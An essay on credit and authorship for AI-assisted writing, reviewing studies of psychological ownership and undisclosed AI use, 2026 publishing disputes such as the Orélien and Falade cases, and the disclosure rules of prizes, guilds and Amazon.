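Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues point out that people who use an AI model get less credit for a good result than blame for a bad one.

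Suppose one reader admires the ticket, and another discovers that the story accuses a real surgeon, by name, of killing the heroine's mother. Both details came from the model. The first reader would probably give Hale little credit for the ticket, and the second would be right to blame her heavily for the accusation. These judgments are consistent, because a person deserves praise for a clever idea only if it was hers, but she can deserve blame for publishing something she failed to check. Similarly, a newspaper editor has to answer for a libel he prints, though nobody thinks he wrote the article.

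Someone who puts their name on a work claims both responsibility for it and credit for its creative decisions, and the asymmetry therefore fits the difference between those two claims. It would still be unfair to deny Hale credit for what she did do, such as the 500 words.

One of the IBM respondents reasoned in the opposite direction, assuming that somebody has to submit a text even if an AI system wrote all of it, and that this implies "some responsibility, and thus, some credit". The step from responsibility to credit is doubtful, because submitting a text makes someone answerable for it but earns them credit only for the decision to submit it.

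The study about a novel seems to conflict with the asymmetry, because participants held the writer less responsible the more help the writer had. They may have taken "responsible" to mean being the source of the novel, as Mag Uidhir does, rather than having to answer for it.

### Tool or agent

The way people describe a model also affects who gets the credit. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, after an AI-generated portrait sold at Christie's for $432,000. They found that people differ in how human-like they think AI is, and that these differences correlate with their views about who is responsible for the art. When the researchers described the AI as an agent rather than a tool, participants gave the artist less credit.

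The IBM survey suggests that a system's behaviour can have a similar effect, since a system that wrote a text unprompted got more credit than one that waited for a request. Design may matter too. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* compared three writing programs that did the same things but were designed to resemble a conversation partner, a set of tools or a kind of magic wand. Each of 18 writers used one version and was interviewed about it. The conversational version drew attention to the ideas that the AI had contributed. An interview study of this size can't show how large the effect is.

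Commercial programs use all three designs. The same researchers examined 12 of them in 2024 and found tool-like features in ten, magical ones in nine and conversational ones in seven. Their typical example of a conversational design was ChatGPT, which uses "I" and streams its answers as if somebody were typing. If Hale feels less like an author after using it than after pressing a button marked "Continue", the difference may have little to do with who made which decisions.

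### Whose story it feels like

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Joshi and Vogel (2024) measured it in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*. They recruited 41 people online, 31 of whom gave valid responses, and asked each person for four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story alone and, for the other three, wrote prompts of different lengths for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Afterwards they answered four questions about ownership, responsibility and their personal and emotional connection to the story, and Joshi and Vogel averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

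| How the participant made the story | Average ownership |
|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Written alone | 6.29 |

Longer prompts contained more of the plot, and the stories resembled those prompts more closely. In a second experiment, 34 other people wrote prompts of up to 250 words, longer than the story they would get back, but their ownership scores stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, compared with 6.2 for a story they had written alone. Some of the feeling of ownership evidently comes from writing the sentences oneself.

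Hale's place on this scale is unclear. Her brief was as long as most of the longest prompts in the first experiment, but it was only 2 per cent as long as her story, about the same proportion as the three-word prompts. Since all the stories in the experiments were the same length, the results can't show whether ownership depends on the prompt's length or on its proportion to the text.

In a third experiment, Joshi and Vogel tried to make people write longer prompts. Some of the 156 participants had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds unless they wrote more. The average prompt grew from about 35 words to about 75, though some people preferred to hold the button. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership when Writing* (2025) reports that such techniques can also increase the feeling of ownership.

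Later studies have tested smaller amounts of AI help. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The program offered one sentence at a time, only on request, and writers could ignore it. People's sense of ownership was still about a point lower for the proposal than for the email on a seven-point scale, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because the text people wrote alone was always the email, and people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal.

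For half of the participants, the program adapted its suggestions to a sample of their own writing. They felt more ownership than the others, by about 0.43 of a point, even though they used more of the AI's text. Imitating people's style can thus make them feel more like authors while they write less, which is a reason not to treat that feeling as a measure of their contribution.

Writers seem to keep more of their sense of ownership when a model comments on their text without rewriting it. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary chat window with a program that attaches the model's comments to particular passages, as an editor does in the margin. With the attached comments, writers felt more control and ownership and revised more precisely, though they also spent more mental effort.

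### Signing it anyway

People sometimes put their names on texts that they don't feel are theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, studied this with postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. In July 2022, 30 people produced four postcards each, in four ways:

1. They wrote the postcard themselves.
2. They edited a postcard written by GPT-3, an early language model, changing up to 30 words.
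3. They chose one of three postcards by GPT-3.
4. They took the single postcard that GPT-3 gave them.

Participants then uploaded the postcards to a website with a box for the author's name, and said whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. They felt that the postcards they had written were theirs and that the others mostly belonged to the AI. Even so, with each of the three methods that used AI, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned it in the author box. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Choosing from three texts didn't make people feel noticeably more ownership or control than taking the only one on offer. Editing made them feel more control, but not clearly more ownership.

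The result for choosing doesn't help Hale, though a sample of 30 people could easily miss a modest effect, and she chose from 40 drafts, not three.

In December 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 96 people. Everyone received two postcards written by GPT-3, but was told that one was by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants picked the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha. The AI was credited by 71 people and Sasha by 79. The paper reports a highly significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of only eight people. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcard attributed to the AI than of the one attributed to Sasha. The IBM respondents also claimed more credit for themselves when their partner was a machine.

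The change in the form seems to matter more than the difference between Sasha and the AI. Fewer than a quarter of participants named the AI when they had to think of it themselves, but nearly three-quarters did when it was on a list. The two studies also differed in other ways, including their participants. Still, many of those who left the AI out in July probably weren't trying to hide anything, and may have thought the box was for the sender's name.

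That would be a natural reading, since people sign postcards much as they sign birthday cards. Some participants gave reasons of this kind, for example that the AI was only a tool for expressing what the sender wanted to say. Others feared that friends would be offended to learn that they couldn't be bothered to write, which implies that the reader would feel misled.

Participants also had a reason to credit Sasha that doesn't apply to a model. "We don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" one wrote. This may explain why people in the novel study thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help.

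### From experiments to bylines

The experiments are very different from a writer publishing a 10,000-word story. Joshi and Vogel's participants wrote about nouns they hadn't chosen, for a fee, and Draxler's described a trip they hadn't taken. A person who has worked on a story for months might feel more ownership of it, or might be more ashamed of the parts she didn't write. Most of the samples also came from online panels, and the researchers sometimes had to discard many of the answers. Joshi and Vogel discarded those of ten of their first 41 participants. The IBM respondents all had experience with generative AI, and almost a third developed, designed or studied it as part of their job.

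The models were also much weaker than today's, but views about machine authorship may be changing more slowly than the models. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* summarises a public survey that Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen ran in 2017 and 2018 and repeated in late 2024 and early 2025. The answers had changed only slightly, although ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Many respondents still connected authorship with human identity and intention, and many were unsure whether a computer could be an author.

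A more serious limitation is that the participants knew who had done what. Hale's readers see only her name, and even she may not be able to tell them exactly what she contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) finds that people misremember what they made with and without AI. According to Imteyaz and colleagues, the errors are worst when people did some steps and AI did others.

People may also fail to notice a contribution at all. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) analysed 638 logs of real collaborations between people and language models, breaking each person's goal into specific requirements and tracing where each one came from. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment*, the findings suggest that the model has little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always recognise as the model's. Neal Stephenson and Ted Chiang think such decisions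 make up much of the art. If Hale had worked through many rounds with the model, she might sincerely remember the ticket as her own idea.

Findings like these can still help settle whether a particular signature misleads people. If most readers assume that the person named on a short story wrote its sentences, Hale misleads them by signing hers without a note, even though some philosophers would accept her as its author. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Researchers could show people a signed story and ask which of the five claims they take the signer to be making, before telling them how the writer made it.

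The answers still wouldn't show what a byline ought to mean. Draxler and colleagues say their studies describe how people declare authorship, not how they should declare it. People who assumed that Chuck Close had printed his *Self-Portrait* himself would be wrong, but he would still be its author.

People assigned credit differently when Epstein and colleagues described the same AI as a tool rather than an agent. The artist had done the same work under both descriptions, so at least one group must have given the artist the wrong amount of credit, and majority opinion can't show which.

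## Rules on bylines and disclosure

In 2026 several agents and publishers had to decide whether to stand behind a book without knowing exactly how its author had written it.

### Falade, Orélien and Hart

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, won a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, after a fourteen-way auction. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) puts the deal at $2.4 million, and Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026) at $2 million. His agent, Marc Gerald of Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026) describes it as a crime novel called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Gerald said the agency had asked Falade about AI while selling the book and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account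 had changed.

Falade says the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice all came from him, and that he can show time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. He also alleged racial bias, according to the OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated".

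SmarterArticles points out that the agency said only that it couldn't vouch for the novel, not that a machine wrote it. That is a reasonable ground for an agent to act on, since agents have to be able to tell publishers where a manuscript came from. But Falade lost the deal without anyone having to prove that a machine wrote the book.

The dispute over *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, lasted longer and produced more evidence. The novel, published by Boréal in Quebec and Grasset in France, won an award and became a bestseller. In September the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, removed it from their longlist after claims that Orélien had written it with AI. The Citizen's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026) reported that he denied this and was compiling a file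 with his publishers to prove that the book was his.

In October Grasset sent the media a letter in which Orélien denied the accusations about AI, writing that no machine had created a single sentence of the book. He admitted that he had plagiarised in the past (The News International, *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing*, 2026). Le Nouvelliste's *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reported on 14 October that Boréal was keeping the novel on sale because the publisher had nothing that established the use of AI with certainty. Three days later, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that he had given up trying to document the novel's origins.

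Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien on 21 October and would not reprint his novel or publish any other books by him. In a statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), it said that new evidence pointed to AI in the writing process, although he had repeatedly assured it that he had never used AI in creating the novel. Bossa (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*, describes the evidence as an outside analysis and traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working documents. Also on 21 October, Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* that he had used AI for "research".

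Boréal conceded that it still didn't know how much AI Orélien had used, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Streit um Bestseller* (2026). Rowohlt, which had long stood by its German translation, cancelled it in November. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a post on the site of a company that sells AI writing software, says that Rowohlt had planned the edition for spring 2027 and objected that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship. The headline of Knipphals's newspaper report, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* (2026), called the book an "AI-written novel", which is more than Boréal had established. An agency report, *Rowohlt streicht Übersetzung von Orélien-Buch* (2026), said more carefully that he was alleged to have used AI.

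Orélien's admission doesn't contradict his letter, since a person can do research with a model and still write every sentence. It fits less well with the assurance Boréal describes, though that depends on whether research counts as part of creating a novel. If Boréal's account is right, its strongest complaint is that he misled it, however many sentences came from a model.

Coral Hart, a romance novelist with some 370 AI-written books, has had no such break with a publisher because she publishes the books herself. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, she says she defines the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines before her system drafts a book. AI then edits the draft, and a human proofreader removes any remaining "AI tells". She mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it, and says that in 16 years nobody had asked about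 her creative process. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* quotes her earlier explanation to *The New York Times* that there is "still a strong stigma" around the technology.

Hart freely admits the kind of AI use that Falade and Orélien deny, yet she is the one still selling books. She broke no promise to a publisher about AI because she never made one.

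### From a ban to silence

Some institutions ban AI, others require some form of disclosure, and others have no rule on it. Several of them revise their rules every year or with each new contract, so the date of each rule matters.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association has one of the stricter rules for its Nebula Awards. In December 2025 it announced that authors would have to disclose any use of a language model, and that voters could judge that use for themselves. After protests it changed the rule, so that using a language model at any point in the writing process disqualifies a work. Taken literally, that might rule out a novelist who did only what Orélien admits to. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman recalls saying that the strict policy isn't a real one unless the association uses outside detection tools.

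The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, bans nothing, but it owns a mark, "Human Authored", that writers may print on books that qualify. Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets out the conditions:

- The book may contain no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated text.
- Spelling and grammar tools that change single words are acceptable, but having AI rewrite full sentences is not.
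- AI may help with outlining and brainstorming only at a very high level. Using it to develop plot or characters falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if none of its text survives.
- AI may suggest the title, but the mark shouldn't go on a cover with AI-generated art.

These conditions let a model do a copy editor's job but not a line editor's, while human editors face no such limit. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* would qualify even though its editor, Gordon Lish, rewrote Raymond Carver's endings. *Nineteen Steps* would apparently qualify too, since the definition requires only that "one or more human beings" wrote the text. The mark therefore doesn't show whether the person named on the cover wrote the book.

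Other certifiers set different limits. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes Authortegrity, a planned scheme that would analyse the text with software, have people check the result, and certify books with at least 50 per cent human-created content. Ruth Hale, who wrote 5 per cent of her story, would fail under either scheme. A novelist who wrote every second chapter could pass one scheme and not the other, and the two labels would look much the same to a shopper.

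Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has required people to tell Amazon about any AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a book. Amazon didn't show this information to buyers when it introduced the rule. Text counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the person edited it heavily afterwards. People don't have to report "AI-assisted" work, which Amazon defines as work they created themselves and then used AI to refine or check. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, under which a work can be both AI-assisted and AI-generated.

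Amazon's distinction therefore depends on who wrote the first draft. Hale would have to report her story. If she had written it herself and a model had then replaced 95 per cent of her words while polishing it, she could probably call it AI-assisted and report nothing, although the Authors Guild would not give it the mark.

The Writers Guild of America dealt with a different worry, that studios would use AI to pay and credit writers less. Under the contract that ended its 2023 strike, which ran until May 2026, AI couldn't count as a writer and its output couldn't count as source material. If a studio gave a screenwriter an AI draft to rewrite, it had to tell her, though not audiences, where the draft came from, and the draft couldn't reduce her credit. She could use AI herself if the studio agreed, but the studio couldn't require her to.

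That contract would have been unusually favorable to someone in Hale's position. If a human first writer had written 9,500 of the 10,000 words, she would fall well below the guild's thresholds for a screenplay credit, but an AI draft from the studio would not have this effect because the guild does not count AI as a writer. The rule makes sense as protection for screenwriters' livelihoods, but it is not an estimate of what the rewriter contributed.

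The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences adopted a much looser rule in April 2025. Under it, generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of an Oscar nomination, and voters would consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. Film-makers didn't have to disclose what they had used. This is close to how people already judge directors, and it has the same problem, because voters see the finished film and not the decisions behind it.

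| Rule | Position on the scale | Byline claim it mainly protects | Comparison it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula Awards, after the December 2025 change | Ban | Skill | Ghostwriter: the model does the writer's own job |
| "Human Authored" mark | Voluntary promise not to use AI text | Skill, and decisions about plot and character | Editor: corrections are fine, rewriting isn't |
| Amazon's self-publishing terms | Disclosure to Amazon | Responsibility | Editor: it matters who wrote the first draft |
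| Writers Guild contract of 2023 | Disclosure between studio and writer | Decisions, and the rights that go with them | Tool: a model can't be a rival writer |
| Academy Awards rule of 2025 | No required disclosure | Decisions | Film director |
| Ordinary practice with ghostwritten books | Silence, if the contract requires it | Meaning and responsibility | Ghostwriter, whom the client may use |

The same comparison can lead to opposite rules. Because people already disagree about ghostwriters, a publisher that thinks of a model as one might ban it from a writing prize, or might let the named author use it without saying so, as many memoirists have done with ghostwriters.

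Hardly any of these rules require writers to tell readers about AI use. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that even Hachette, which cancelled a novel over suspected AI use in March 2026, requires authors to disclose AI use to the publisher. Publishers have their own reasons for asking, including that American copyright law may not protect AI-generated text. A writer could comply fully with Hachette's rule or Amazon's while her readers still believed she wrote every word.

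### Credit lists and the four roles

A list of contributors could also replace the single name, as in film credits. Scientific journals have moved in this direction. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed that papers list contributors, describe what each did, and name guarantors who answer for the whole paper. Many journals now use CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles that separates, for example, having the idea, writing the first draft, and reviewing and editing it.

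For Hale's story, a list of two lines would tell readers far more than "by Ruth Hale" does.

However, credit is harder to divide for a novel than for a film. A film crew splits the work into jobs before it starts, so the gaffer knows that he did the lighting. Someone who writes a chapter with a model may propose a scene, reject the model's version, keep one phrase from it and change her mind about the plot because of that phrase. She would have to work out afterwards who did what, and experiments suggest that people do this badly. Readers might not value the effort either, since few want to see on the title page who came up with a plot twist.

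The list also works best when readers know how much work each credit covers. "Plot: Ruth Hale" could mean a chapter-by-chapter outline or just the words "two sisters fall out". Self-published novelists have no equivalent of the Writers Guild's arbiters, who read every draft to judge how much each writer contributed.

A proposal for academic papers goes further and drops the word "author". People would be listed as Contributor, Writer, Spokesperson or Guarantor, and one person could hold several roles. Judging by their names, these roles match most of the claims in a byline. The Writer claims the skill in the prose, the Spokesperson explains what the work is meant to say, the Guarantor answers for it, and Contributors share the decisions. None of the roles covers ownership, which contracts would still have to settle.

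In Hale's case, the model did most of the Writer's work, and Hale is the Spokesperson and the Guarantor. Both contributed, and whoever runs the scheme decides whether the model may be listed as a contributor. Medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. The four roles would avoid that objection, since only the Guarantor has to be responsible.

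These roles also fit celebrity books well. Millie Bobby Brown was a Contributor to *Nineteen Steps* and its Spokesperson, and Kathleen McGurl was the Writer. Much of the anger came from readers who took Brown's name to mean that she had also written the book. If *Open* had credited J. R. Moehringer as its Writer, he would have heard an interviewer praise him in that role and had no reason to shout.

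The scheme suits novels in general less well. A paper contains claims that can be false, so somebody has to guarantee them, and when several specialists are involved it helps to know who. A novel contains few such claims, though it can still be libellous or plagiarised. Its readers mostly care about the Writer and whoever made the creative decisions, and "Contributor" is a poor name for the latter. It would put Isao Takahata, who directed *Grave of the Fireflies*, under the same heading as an artist who drew the frames between key poses. A scheme for fiction would need something like "Director", and people would then argue again about who deserves that title.

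### The case for telling readers

When the Authors Guild launched its mark in January 2025, it argued that readers have a right to know whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. People who see one name on a novel usually assume that person wrote the sentences, and they spend money and many hours on it partly for that reason. If the assumption is wrong, the writer has left them with a false belief that a line of print would have corrected.

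Hart points out in reply that critics praised Orélien's novel before the controversy and that it sold well. She asked AFP whether someone who hates a book only after seeing an AI label hates the book or just AI. She also says that readers return bad books, and estimates that hers have sold more than a million copies.

She is right that a label doesn't make a page any worse, but it can change what a reader has reason to admire. A collector who loved a painting until he learned it was a forgery has a reason beyond prejudice against forgers, because he had mistaken one person's achievement for another's. A reader who admired the train ticket in Hale's story as an insight into grief could sensibly feel the same. Sales show that people enjoyed Hart's books, but not that they wouldn't have cared how she made them. She could find out by labelling half of the books.

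Her argument is stronger for readers who want a particular kind of story and care little who wrote it. The only harm disclosure might do them is to put them off a book they would have enjoyed.

### The case against

The most practical objection is that disclosure carries a stigma, so the harm falls entirely on authors honest enough to disclose. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports from the BookBub survey that about a third of the authors used generative AI for plotting or writing, mostly without telling readers. Academic authors often have explicit rules to follow, but only a negligible percentage seem to disclose their AI use, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026).

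In *The AI Hypocrisy* (2026), Penn found something similar in fan fiction. In one fandom, 7 of 598 works (1.2 per cent) contained tags left behind by the model Claude, but a scan of writing style marked 21.2 per cent as AI-like. Penn warns that such scans often flag people who used no AI, so the real figure could be much lower. He concludes that the more a community condemns AI, the stronger the reason to hide it, so audiences should respect writers who disclose. This seems right, though it asks readers to change first. Publishers could make disclosure easier by treating disclosed and concealed use very differently, and there is some sign of this. They have brought out books written partly or entirely with language models, and those books disclosed it, according to *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* in the newsletter countercraft.

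Human authorship is also hard to prove. The Authors Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, so writers certify their own books. The Guild verifies their identity, limits how many titles they can register in a year and can sue those who misuse the mark. It compares self-certification to a publishing contract, in which the writer promises that the work is original and the publisher doesn't check. That is a fair defence, but the mark's reliability still depends on writers' honesty.

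A publisher that relied on detection software would accuse many innocent writers, even if the software were good. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which a model wrote 100, and uses software that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 manuscripts correctly and 18 by mistake, so one accused writer in six would be innocent. If a model had written only 10 of the manuscripts, the software would flag 9 of them and about 20 others, so most of the accused writers would be innocent.

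Writers then have to prove that they didn't use AI. Rachel Noorda, who studies publishing, asked in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) how authors who haven't used AI will prove the "humanness" of their writing. When Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*, she offered drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Such evidence is good, but a writer who deletes old files has none, and a dishonest writer could ask a model to produce rough drafts.

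Evidence against a writer can mislead too. An AI tag in a working file may show that something in the file came from a model, but not whether it was a paragraph of the novel or a summary of a history book. In the *Shy Girl* case, the novelist Mia Ballard told *The New York Times* that someone else had used AI while editing the book, without her knowledge. If her account is true, she couldn't have disclosed the AI use because she didn't know about it. According to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), there is still no final consensus about how she wrote the book.

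These difficulties are a stronger argument against punishing people on suspicion than against asking for disclosure. Publishers routinely rely on promises they cannot check. A rule that asks for disclosure and punishes only proven lies would catch few liars, but writers who want to be honest would know what to disclose.

Some critics of the Authors Guild think the label should go on AI-generated books rather than human-written ones. Friedman quotes a writer who wondered whether shoppers would assume that every book without the mark was written by AI. The Guild agrees that books with significant AI-generated text should carry a label, and says it has campaigned since 2023 for a law requiring one. Until such a law exists, shoppers can't tell whether an unmarked book was written with AI, because its author may never have heard of the scheme.

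The last objection is that publishers who insist on disclosure of AI have kept quiet about ghostwriters for more than a century. In the experiment about a novelist's assistant, people thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help, so the public may not share the publishers' priorities. A publisher can answer that it always knows about a ghostwriter, usually because it arranged the contract, whereas Boréal says Orélien had assured it there was no AI. This explains why publishers feel deceived about AI but not about ghostwriters, but in both cases readers don't know who wrote the sentences.

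The consistent rule is to disclose both ghostwriting and AI use. This would be a small change for publishers, since James Patterson's covers already name his collaborators. It would also remove the argument that AI use can go undisclosed because ghostwriting does, which is the only argument for silence about AI that doesn't depend on stigma or the difficulty of proof.

### A credit line for the story

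Hale doesn't need a new vocabulary to be honest about her story. She could put this under the title:

> *Ruth Hale wrote the brief for this story, chose it from 40 drafts by a language model, and rewrote about 500 of its 10,000 words. She takes responsibility for all of it.*

The line should go there, not in the acknowledgements, where many readers of *Nineteen Steps* found McGurl's name too late. In it she claims modest credit for decisions and skill, and takes full responsibility. It leaves out ownership, which belongs on the copyright page. It also doesn't reveal who thought of the train ticket, though most readers would guess correctly because 9,500 words came from the model. She could remove the doubt by publishing the brief online.

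If she had spent four months correcting the story scene by scene, the line would understate her part, and she could write this instead:

> *Written and directed by Ruth Hale, from her own outline. A language model produced most of the sentences, which she revised with it over four months.*

The word "written" is doubtful there. If the model produced most of the sentences, "Directed by Ruth Hale" would be safer, and readers who had never seen that phrase on a short story would at least wonder what it meant.
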